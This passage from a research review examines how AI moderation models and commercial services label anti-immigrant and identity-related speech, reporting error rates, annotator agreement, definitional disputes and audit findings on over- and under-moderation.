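| Qwen3.5, two questions, with reasoning | 37.3% | 77.6% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, without reasoning | 38.9% | 76.0% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5.2 made far fewer wrong flags with two questions, but it also missed more hostility. The average of its two error rates is about 21% with either prompt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a model that simply flags less, which a higher threshold would also achieve. (Most of these comments have a label from only one person, so human slips inflate all the error rates. On the 1,200 comments that at least three people labelled, agreement was 84.4% with two questions and 77.3% with one.)

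Developers can use a model's labels to train smaller classifiers, so errors in the labels can spread to those classifiers. Labelling the whole pool with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while the 5,000 human labels cost $416. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels made about 2.2 wrong flags for every miss, close to the 2.1 for classifiers trained on human labels. The ratio was 3.2 for classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels.

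The classifiers trained on machine labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Depending on the classifier, confidence was above 0.9 for 11% to 30% of errors with GPT-5.2's labels, 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's, and 2% to 14% with human labels. A site that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch a smaller share of the machine-label classifiers' errors.

### Politicians, borders and welfare

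Hakimi and colleagues also used software that groups similar texts to sort the comments into 22 topics. For six of these topics, the table shows the share of comments that people and GPT-5.2 each labelled anti-immigrant, and how often the model's label matched the human one.

| Topic | Comments | People | One question | Two questions | Agreement, one question | Agreement, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
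| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 60% | 75% |
| Merkel, her party and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 72% | 78% |
| Hostility to a particular person | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 73% | 87% |
| Violent crime and public safety | 66 | 44% | 65% | 48% | 67% | 65% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 43% | 51% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 68% | 50% |

As its designers hoped, the two-question prompt brought the share of welfare comments the model flagged almost down to the human level and raised agreement. The model still disagreed with people on about a quarter of these comments, wrongly flagging about 38 and missing about 35. Similar totals hid even more error on Islam, where the model and the annotators flagged nearly the same number of comments but chose the same label only half the time.

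Border control was the only topic that every version flagged heavily. When asked two questions, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 25 of the 34 comments that people considered non-hostile. The researchers suggest that border vocabulary appears so often with negative language that neither prompt helps. They add that the topic has too few comments to affect the overall results.

The paper gives less attention to the topic of Merkel and 2015, but this topic accounts for more wrong flags. Angela Merkel was chancellor when the border opened. People labelled only 18% of these comments anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 labelled 39% that way, even when asked two questions. By the same arithmetic as before, the model wrongly flagged about 47 of roughly 180 non-hostile comments and missed almost no hostile ones. The second question should filter out anger at a politician over immigration, so the model still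 seems to use the shortcut on this topic, though to a lesser extent.

The differences between the model's labels and people's also vary by party account. GPT-5.2 with two questions labelled more comments anti-immigrant than people did under the videos of the centre-right CDU (31.7% against 24.3%), but fewer under the Greens' videos (15.7% against 19.2%). The party account shows where a comment appeared, not what the commenter believed, and only 229 of the comments were under the Greens' videos.

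### How far people agree

All these error rates treat the human label as correct, so they are only as good as the agreement behind it. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two people's labels for the same comment differ, and $D_e$ is how often two labels would differ if someone shuffled them among all the comments. About 24% of the labels here are "anti-immigrant", so two shuffled labels would differ about $2\times 0.24\times 0.76$, or 36.5%, of the time. In the test set, two people's labels for the same comment differed 20% of the time, so alpha is about $1-0.20/0.365$, or 0.45. (The reported value is 0.46.) Alpha is much lower than the 80% agreement rate because people would agree more than 60% of the time by chance.

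Agreement (alpha) on negative portrayal was 0.49 for the 200 comments that all six people labelled and 0.43 for another 950 that three people labelled. Agreement on whether a comment referred to immigration was higher, at 0.57 to 0.59. People can usually tell whether a comment concerns immigration but often disagree about whether it is hostile. All these values are well above the early trial's 0.175, but the second group had different members, and the team had dropped one person whose answers on negative portrayal rarely matched the others'.

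People barely agreed with each other about border control (alpha was 0.06, based on only 13 comments), so their ratings provide hardly any standard for judging a model on this topic. But random human inconsistency alone would produce errors in both directions, and in nearly all of GPT-5.2's disagreements with people about border control, the model flagged a comment that people did not.

One annotator labelled 65% of the welfare comments anti-immigrant, while the other five each labelled between 18% and 33% that way. On comments cheering for the far-right AfD, the same annotator's rate was close to the others'. The team did not ask about the annotators' politics, so it is unknown whether political views explain the difference.

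As a check, an independent expert labelled 120 comments without seeing the other labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them but with Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. Some of the expert's notes describe a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation".

### When the definition includes a policy

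That note departs from the study's own guidelines. The second question lists "deportation rhetoric" as a form of negative portrayal, and the full German version adds calls for stricter borders. Read literally, it would make "We should deport people who entered illegally" anti-immigrant without any insult or stereotype. The expert seems to have applied a narrower rule than the written one, and the crowd may have done the same. If so, some of the models' "errors" about borders are faithful readings of the guidelines. (Others are not. "This border was protected before too", which GPT-5.2 flagged with one question, doesn't call for anything.)

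There is a reasonable case for the broad definition. People often express hostility by demanding removal, and immigrants who read "send them all back" can understand that they are unwelcome even though it contains no slur. If a definition exempted anything phrased as policy, hostile commenters could learn to phrase their comments that way. Statements of blame such as "they take our jobs" also stereotype a group while making a claim about the economy. A broad label also suits researchers who want to measure how hostile a discussion feels, because labelling a post in a dataset does not remove it.

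The case against the label is stronger once a platform uses it to decide what to remove. Deportation is a legal measure that governments carry out, and parties campaign on it. The phrase "deportation rhetoric" covers a call to deport people convicted of violent crimes as well as a call to deport everyone of a certain religion. Claims about the effect of immigration on wages or housing can be true or false, and people need to be able to argue about them. A classifier trained on this label would learn to flag one side's proposals in a political dispute, even on a platform such as Facebook, whose rules allow criticism of immigration policy. Hakimi and colleagues themselves warn that, without human oversight, such classifiers could suppress legitimate political speech.

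If people labelled some peaceful calls for deportation anti-immigrant, a platform that allows such calls would find more wrong flags than the 15% in the table. The study cannot show how many more, because none of its 22 topics isolates calls for deportation.

The HatEval competition used a stricter test. *RAFT*, a collection of text-classification tasks (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), reproduces its guidelines. A tweet counted as hate speech against immigrants only if it met two conditions. Its main target had to be immigrants or refugees, or a person attacked for belonging to that group. The tweet also had to spread, incite, promote or justify hatred or violence towards the target, or aim to dehumanise, hurt or intimidate it.

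| Content | Two-question guidelines | Single-question prompt | HatEval guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for deportation | Counts | Counts | Not listed |
| Call for stricter borders | Counts | Counts | Not listed |
| Migrants as a burden on public resources | Counts | Counts | Listed, if both conditions hold |
| Opposition to an immigration policy | Not listed | Counts | Not listed |
| Insult to police or public servants | Not listed | Not listed | Excluded |

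HatEval's guidelines still leave much to annotators' judgement. Their list of possible hate speech includes references to some backgrounds or ethnicities as "a threat to the national security or welfare" or as competitors for government resources. An ordinary argument about the cost of asylum could come close to that, and only the condition about hatred would exclude it. The guidelines do not mention walls or borders, so annotators had to decide whether "build the wall" promotes hatred. That may have contributed to the slogan's very different labels in the training and test data.

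The annotators also did not always apply the first condition strictly. Basile and colleagues give an example of a hateful but non-aggressive tweet, which tells the French president that "international powers" planned the migrant crisis to change the identity of European peoples. This conspiracy theory presents migrants as a threat but accuses other people, so a strict reader of the guidelines could have decided that the tweet did not meet the condition.

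*xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single hate-speech label with ten questions, including whether a text targets a protected group, dehumanises it, calls for its exclusion or wishes violence on it. A platform could use the separate answers to act on dehumanisation but leave alone a post that only calls for deportation. Someone would still have to decide which answers justify removal.

### What test sentences about immigrants cover

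*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used test for hate speech classifiers, leaves out the difficult cases. Its 3,728 short test cases cover 29 abilities, such as recognising threats, negation and misspelt insults, but not recognising criticism of immigration policy. Many of the harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". The researchers excluded types of speech on which the literature and the 21 campaign-group staff they interviewed lacked a consensus. Agreement among their annotators was 0.93, about twice the figure for the German comments, largely because they had kept only clear cases.

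Perspective made many errors even on clear cases. In December 2020, its identity-attack score correctly classified 80.5% of the 421 template sentences about immigrants, at a threshold of 0.5. But 325 of those sentences are hateful, so flagging every one would have scored 77%. Across all groups, Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful cases but left only 48.2% of the harmless ones unflagged. It did worst on negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", where it was right 3.8% of the time, which means a system like this also flags people who defend immigrants.

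Newer models do much better on these sentences, but they can still mistake hostility to immigrants for comment on policy. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four Chinese language models in September 2026. All four scored above 95% when hateful and harmless cases counted equally. One, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political commentary.

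HateCheck labels that sentence hateful, and few would dispute the label if the sentence said "Black people" instead of "immigrants". A reader could take the "immigrants" version as an opinion about who should be allowed to hold office, which citizenship laws do regulate. That version is still hostile on most readings, but changing the group also changes what the sentence could mean, so the model's different results for the two versions are not clearly a double standard.

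Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's written definition, which protects national origin but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. A definition's wording can therefore cause under-moderation as easily as "deportation rhetoric" can cause over-moderation.

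Models can also identify a statement about policy when its wording is clear. *HateXScore* (2026), a study of the reasons models give for their decisions, includes an example in which a model classified "Cut immigration by at least 75%!" as political opinion, not hate speech. That sentence gives a number and doesn't describe anyone, so it is much easier to classify than an angry comment about Merkel.

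### Separate labels for rudeness and intolerance

Another approach is to label each post for several properties. Bianchi and colleagues used four labels for incivility and two for intolerance. Their annotators labelled "Fuck ICE!" as profanity and an insult, both forms of incivility, so a site that acts only on intolerance would leave it up. Another tweet, which complains about "illegals voting for more handouts" and calls liberals frauds, received all four incivility labels and the intolerance label for discrimination.

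Ten students labeled the tweets in a process that took more work than a crowd vote. They trained until their agreement (alpha) reached at least 0.68 for two weeks in a row, then discussed every disagreement until they settled it. They gave no label to 22,007 of the 40,136 tweets, more than half, even though the sample was weighted towards toxic tweets. Trained readers evidently find a great deal of talk about immigration neither rude nor intolerant.

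Better labels did not guarantee a better classifier. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on HateCheck's sentences about immigrants, counting any prediction of intolerance as "hateful." The best model classified 71% of the sentences correctly, fewer than a system that flags every sentence would. The low score may partly reflect differences between HateCheck's invented sentences and tweets, and between its definition of hate and theirs.

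The six labels also don't resolve the hardest case, a calm demand for deportation. They separate swearing at an agency from contempt for a group, but none of them is for policy proposals. An annotator has to label the demand as discrimination, label it as hostility, or give it no label.

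## What do audits find when a post mentions a minority group?

Moderation services often give harmless posts a higher score when they name gay people, Muslims or Jews, and the same services miss much of the hatred that people express politely. The size of the effect depends heavily on the service and the test material. Several newer systems score almost any friendly sentence about a group near zero. Evidence about immigrants is limited and comes mostly from one audit.

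### Testing a system from outside

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data or inner workings of a commercial moderation service, but they can send it texts and record the scores, as any customer can. To find errors this way, an auditor needs texts whose correct treatment is already settled. Some auditors use real posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Others write their own sentences, as was done for HateCheck, which gives them control over every word.

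In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. Perspective accepted only one query a second, and one part of the study took two weeks of continuous requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also charge for their services, so few researchers can afford an audit on this scale.

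The auditor then needs a measure of unequal treatment. The simplest is the gap in false positive rates. If a service flags 30 of 200 harmless posts about Muslims (15%) and 10 of 200 harmless posts about Christians (5%), the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap changes with the threshold for flagging, and disappears when the threshold is so high that the service flags nothing.

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, whatever threshold is used for moderation, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. Calculated for one group alone, it can hide bias. Suppose that posts about Muslims score 0.6 if harmless and 0.9 if hateful, while other posts score 0.1 if harmless and 0.5 if hateful. The AUC is 100% within each set because the hateful posts always score higher, but no single threshold separates hateful from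 harmless posts in both.

Pinned ROC AUC, which Dixon and colleagues introduced, detects this by mixing posts about the group with an equal number of posts from the whole dataset. If the other half in the example contains only posts about other subjects, hateful posts outscore harmless ones in three of the four pairings, which gives 75%. The exception is a hateful post at 0.5 against a harmless post about Muslims at 0.6. But the result would also be 75% if the two sets of scores were swapped, so that posts about Muslims scored too low. A low value therefore shows that treatment is unequal, but not whether the group is over-moderated or under-moderated.

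"Being Christian is fun" received an average hate score of 0.36 across the five services, and "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42. Hartmann and colleagues calculate the counterfactual score difference by subtracting the minority version's score from the majority version's, which gives −0.06. A negative difference means that the minority version received the higher hate score. The difference changes the outcome only on a site whose threshold falls between the two scores.

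Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, use a ratio instead. Their "speech suppression" score for a group $i$ is

$$\frac{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{permitted text about group } i)}{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{any permitted text})}$$

For example, in a collection of longer texts that combines film and television summaries with OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 3% of all permitted texts but about 16% of permitted texts about men, which gives a score of 5. For services that return only scores, the researchers compare median scores in the same way. A ratio makes strict and lenient services comparable but doesn't show how many texts are affected. A score of 2 can represent more wrongly flagged posts than a score of 5 if the service with the lower score flags many more texts overall.

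### One model, very different error rates

Hartmann and colleagues used four labelled datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments, HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

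| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

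(For OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, the paper prints 33.2%. That would make the service about 81% accurate on a balanced dataset, and the paper reports 70.3%, which implies the 54% in the table.)

Perspective's false positive rate is almost 13 times as high on HateXplain as on Civil Comments. Civil Comments comes from Jigsaw, the company that makes Perspective, so the service may have had an advantage there. The harmless posts in HateXplain also seem cruder. Hartmann and colleagues hid words one at a time to measure how much each contributed to a wrong flag. The five words that contributed most for Perspective on HateXplain were "gay", "fucked", "loser", "coward" and "balls". Only "gay" names a group, and a model that measures rudeness should score the other four as rude.

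Google's rates are so high that they need another explanation. On ToxiGen, its service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. The service returns scores in 16 categories, and some of these are subjects rather than offences, such as "Religion & belief", "Health", "Politics" and "Legal". Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset. Their published list includes all 16, so subject categories may have contributed to the high rates. If they did, the service would have flagged harmless sentences about Jews for being about religion.

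Proebsting and colleagues, who took the highest score across all categories, saw this in their collection of longer texts, where those about non-Christian religions scored high for "Religion & Belief" and those about disability scored high for "Health". Google's extreme figures therefore probably result largely from how the auditors combined the scores. A careless customer could make the same mistake. If a site held posts that scored high in any of the 16 categories, it would probably hold a calm post about asylum law because it is political.

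*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Google, ranking it the fairest of four services, ahead of OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai. The study compared the share of comments that each service flagged for different groups, whether or not the comments deserved to be flagged. Google's service also flagged far more comments than the others, and a service that flags nearly everything will treat all groups alike by this measure.

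The same measure can also exaggerate bias. OpenAI's flag rate differed by 13.2 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and those about people of other orientations, and by 5.1 points between comments about white people and those about other ethnic groups. If comments about gay people contain more abuse, an accurate classifier would produce a gap too. Achara and Chhabra partly corrected for this by separately analysing comments that another model had rated as negative towards the group, and sexual orientation still stood out on every service. Raising the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer and Google less fair.

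### What happens when only the group changes

For their counterfactual test, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 neutral words for minorities with majority counterparts, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". They swapped the words in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 posts from HateXplain.

Words for sexual minorities raised scores on every service. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay", enough to push many harmless posts over a threshold, but only −0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and only in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, other words already bring the score close to its maximum, so naming the group adds little. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall.

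By contrast, words for Latinos mostly scored lower than "white". The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about Latinos and Asians, which would be the reverse of how a model learns to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. Lower scores make both harmless and abusive posts less likely to be flagged.

Hartmann and colleagues chose the eight groups because they could match them across their datasets, and immigrants were not among them. Muslims and Latinos are the nearest substitutes in American and European debates about immigration, but the results for those two groups point in opposite directions, so they don't help much in predicting how the word "immigrant" affects a score.

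Swapping groups also works badly in sentences about immigration, because it can change what they mean. One HateXplain post is a complaint that a town has "large amounts of muslim immigration". Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" turns it into a complaint that hardly anyone makes. The template sentences avoid this problem, so they are better evidence on whether a word alone raises the score.

Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 wrongly flagged texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen and recorded why each service had probably gone wrong. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for anywhere from 6% of the reasons for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Texts that described a hateful subject without endorsing it made up another 9% to 35%, and counter-speech 6% to 9%. Group words therefore contribute to wrong flags, but on most services other causes were more common than a bare mention. The researchers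 also concluded that some of the texts labelled harmless were hateful, up to 13% in Perspective's case, so the false positive rates are somewhat too high.

### The argument around the word

Proebsting and colleagues tested Perspective, Google, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard (a language model adapted for moderation) and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes. They used about 544,000 short texts and 24,000 longer ones to compare nine broad groups, such as men, Christians and non-white people, but again the groups did not include immigrants. In posts they tagged by vocabulary, the researchers counted "illegal alien" as slang for non-white people, which merges immigration status with race.

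Most of the short texts come from a set of comments that people had labeled with the groups mentioned. The table shows the group with the highest suppression score on each of the three services that return a yes-or-no flag. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Service | Comments about | Permitted comments flagged | All permitted comments flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
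| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions | 51% | 22% | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard | White people | 48% | 19% | 2.5 |
| Claude | White people | 63% | 32% | 2.0 |

(Claude's overall rate on short texts is 0.6 in the paper's text, but nearly doubling that for comments about white people would take it past 100%.) Perspective came closest to equal treatment, and its worst ratio on short texts was 1.6, for comments about LGBT people.

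White people are at the top of the table, which would be odd if these models simply penalised minorities. A more likely explanation is that people who write "white people" in a comment section are often arguing about race. The researchers' results on template sentences, where no argument surrounds the word, support a similar explanation for religion. OpenAI's ratio for non-Christian religions fell from 2.3 to 0.1 on the templates, which means that the endpoint flagged them a tenth as often as the average template. According to Proebsting and colleagues, OpenAI had trained its model on sentences of this kind, which may partly explain the low figure. The training had not worked for LGBT terms, whose ratio was 3.6. For Claude, the word "white" alone did seem to matter, with a ratio of 5.2.

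OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged half of the permitted real comments about non-Christian religions. A developer who tested it only with templates would have missed this, because it handled templates that mentioned Islam or Judaism well. In a statistical model that accounted for length, slang and the other groups mentioned, mentioning a non-Christian religion still roughly tripled the odds of a wrong flag.

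Proebsting and colleagues then read 50 wrongly flagged short texts per service. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of Claude's, but in 6 of Perspective's. Crude language was more often the cause of Perspective's errors. Claude blocked a comment saying Islamic law is incompatible with American culture, and another about "cultural Marxists" that mentions how many people want to emigrate to the United States.

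Whether these flags are errors depends on the site's rules. The dataset's labels record whether people found a comment toxic, while Anthropic's prompt told Claude to block hate speech and "harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories". A civil comment can therefore be labeled non-toxic and still break the prompt's rules. The readers found biased speech against a named group in 23 of OpenAI's 50 "wrong" flags. A site that allows any civil comment would count all 50 as over-moderation, but one with a strict rule against prejudice might defend those 23.

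### Immigrants in a million invented sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did include immigrants in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built hateful sentences from interchangeable parts: "All" or "Some", one of 125 group terms, a hostile phrase and usually an ending that incites action. Six of the terms refer to immigration status: immigrants, illegal immigrants, migrants, refugees, asylum seekers and a slur for migrants. They added friendly and neutral sentences for comparison, bringing the total to more than 1.3 million sentences.

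The researchers gave these sentences to seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). These are the average scores for hateful sentences across all seven, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Target of the hateful sentence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 |
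| Race | 0.786 |
| Gender | 0.769 |
| Religion | 0.737 |
| Immigration status | 0.686 |
| Education | 0.557 |
| Ideology | 0.557 |

Hatred of migrants scores higher than hatred of graduate students but lower than racial hatred. The difference of 0.10 from race could mean that the systems protect migrants less, which would fit the small gap that Wang and Song found in one Chinese model, but it could also reflect the vocabulary tested. Roughly three quarters of the racial terms are slurs, compared with one of the six terms for migrants, and slurs can raise scores a great deal. Even "All [slur] are great people" averaged 0.616 with the harshest anti-Black slur. Comparing only neutral terms would settle this, but the paper's text gives no score for any single migrant term, so it is also unclear whether "refugees" and "illegal immigrants" score differently.

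Definitions may also contribute. The prompt asked the language models to rate a text for hate speech without saying which groups the rule protects, so each model had to apply its own definition. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, each model gave consistent answers across ten prompts, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. For clear-cut sentences like these, the choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt.

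By the paper's description, nearly every sentence in the set behind the 0.686 average includes a call to act, so the score does not measure everyday hostility towards immigrants. Phrases such as "are taking jobs from us" are, on their own, close to the economic claims that German annotators found hard to classify, but only one sentence in 71 stops there. About 63% continue with something like "and they need to be exterminated" or "Let's burn their building down", and the rest with a milder call to act. An average of 0.686 for such material suggests that some systems under-moderate serious threats against migrants. The average does not show how many sentences fall below the threshold, so it is uncertain how many of the threats would stay online.

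Scores differed far more between systems than between categories. Across all the hateful sentences, Perspective averaged 0.514 and Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.943. Some of that spread comes from the scales used, since Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, while the language models rated severity from 1 to 10. The language models were also inconsistent in how they turned ratings into decisions. Mistral Large started flagging sentences about Christians at a rating of about 0.4, sentences about Asians at about 0.5, and sentences with anti-Black slurs above 0.6.

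### Friendly sentences and unpopular groups

Fasching and Lelkes provide the best evidence that naming a group is not enough to get a post flagged. Friendly sentences without slurs, such as "All immigrants are great people", had average scores below 0.02 on most systems and about 0.1 on Mistral's endpoint and Perspective.

These averages limit how many friendly sentences could be wrongly flagged. Because scores cannot be negative, the share of sentences above a threshold can be at most the average score divided by the threshold. OpenAI's endpoint flags hate at about 0.40, a value that Proebsting and colleagues worked out independently. With an average of 0.02, it could flag at most 5% of the friendly sentences. Mistral's endpoint flags at about 0.63, so given its average, it could flag at most 16%.

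That is a great improvement on the classifier that Dixon and colleagues examined in 2017. But harmless sentences are easiest to classify correctly when they contain praise. When Hartmann and colleagues looked at *missed* hate, they found that words like "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the scores, and "great people" presumably does the same. "We should deport people who entered illegally" has no such positive words. The friendly sentences show that a post can name a group without being flagged when the words around the name are positive. They don't show what happens in an angry but permitted argument about border control, the kind of post that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged so often in the German study.

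Many of the remaining high scores from Mistral's endpoint are for sentences about particular groups. It gave friendly sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan more than 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. For "alt-right members", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged zero. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's endpoint relies mainly on the group's identity and OpenAI's on the tone of the sentence. They class the high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want to catch "All KKK members are great people", so OpenAI's 0.03 would be the error there.

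The systems also differed in how they scored hateful sentences about political groups. Attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint and 0.943 on Mistral's. Political ideology is not a protected characteristic under most hate speech rules, so the low average for ideological groups is roughly consistent with those rules. A site that used Mistral's endpoint would treat hostility to "woke people" almost as severely as hostility to Asians, which averaged 0.999 there.

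### Hatred without slurs

Moderation services also miss many hateful posts because they rely on particular words. The five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested missed 36% to 75% of the hate in ToxiGen, whose hateful sentences are mostly polite. The researchers disagreed with some of ToxiGen's labels, but the services also missed 22% to 55% of the hate in SBIC, which consists of real posts. Some writers avoid the usual names for a group, and unfamiliar or coded names made up 15% of the reasons that the readers recorded for Amazon's misses.

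Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found the same weakness in AutoMod, a chat filter that the large live video site Twitch offers its streamers. The researchers opened their own channels, where nobody else would see the messages, and had bots post comments from four hate speech datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to messages that AutoMod had missed, it flagged all of those messages.

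AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such messages. The researchers built these examples to test whether the filter accounts for context, so ordinary chat would produce far fewer wrong blocks. The 22% figure does not describe Twitch's moderation as a whole. Some messages, most of them with slurs, never reached AutoMod, probably because Twitch filters them earlier.

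### From test sets to live platforms

Half the texts in Hartmann and colleagues' datasets are hateful, and so are more than two thirds of Fasching and Lelkes's sentences. Hateful posts are much rarer on a live site, so these datasets cannot show what share of its flags would be wrong. False positive rates also don't transfer directly from a dataset to a platform. Perspective's rates of 3.3% and 42.3% were measured in the same year. The rate might be close to the lower figure on a forum for polite policy debate and closer to the higher one on a forum full of swearing. Measuring it would require a random sample of the forum's own posts.

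Invented sentences isolate the effect of a word, but each one counts equally in the average, whether people post similar sentences often or never. They also lack the context of a conversation, an author or a linked news story, any of which can change what a remark about migrants means. Apart from the Twitch study, these audits examined services that websites can buy or use for free. Their findings may not apply to Facebook and YouTube, which run their own systems with different thresholds, human reviewers and appeals.

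Some of the audited models have changed or will soon be shut down. Hartmann and colleagues list OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007, and Fasching and Lelkes used omni-moderation-latest, a newer model that also handles images. The language models in Fasching and Lelkes's study date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer generations. Perspective will close at the end of December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues tested Microsoft's Content Moderator, but none of the five audits covers Azure AI Content Safety, the Microsoft service whose rules explicitly protect immigration status.

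These audits cannot show whether OpenAI's updates removed earlier models' errors. Each audit used different texts and measures, so a lower error rate in a later one could come from an easier test. To find out, someone would have to send the same comments about Islam or immigration to successive versions of the endpoint, and OpenAI would have to keep the old versions available.

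## Are members of minority groups flagged more for their own speech?

The evidence indicates that Black Americans are flagged more for their own speech, although the best-known error rates come from research classifiers built in 2019 and are measured by dialect rather than race. Moderation systems also flag people of any background who repeat hostile words to report or answer them. In the one test that counted replies defending migrants separately, those replies were wrongly flagged much less often than most.

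### Tweets in African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Neither sentence names a group. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the two sentences mean the same thing and neither is rude.

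The researchers used two public sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on geotagged tweets and census data to identify words typical of areas with many Black residents or many white residents. They then trained a classifier on each set and counted its mistakes on tweets left out of training. Each percentage below is the share of tweets with other labels that the classifier wrongly put in the category.

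| Training set | Category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 25,000 tweets | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 tweets | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The second classifier was too lenient with white-aligned tweets, as well as too strict with tweets in African American English. The "normal" row shows that it passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had called abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

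The 46.3% includes tweets that annotators had labelled hate speech and the classifier labelled merely offensive, so it is not quite a false positive rate for harmless tweets. But the table may also understate the error, because if annotators misread the dialect and labelled a harmless tweet offensive, the classifier's flag counts as correct.

There is good evidence that annotators misread African American English. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were "yes". That share fell to 33.1% when the instructions told workers the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Hiring more Black annotators might not be enough to fix the problem, because in later experiments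 on annotators' beliefs, Sap and colleagues found that annotators' own race made no difference to how they rated posts in the dialect.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five datasets, including the two above. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned language. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the results are flag rates, not error rates. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet set classified 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive and another 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets. Nearly every other category of abuse showed a gap in the same direction.

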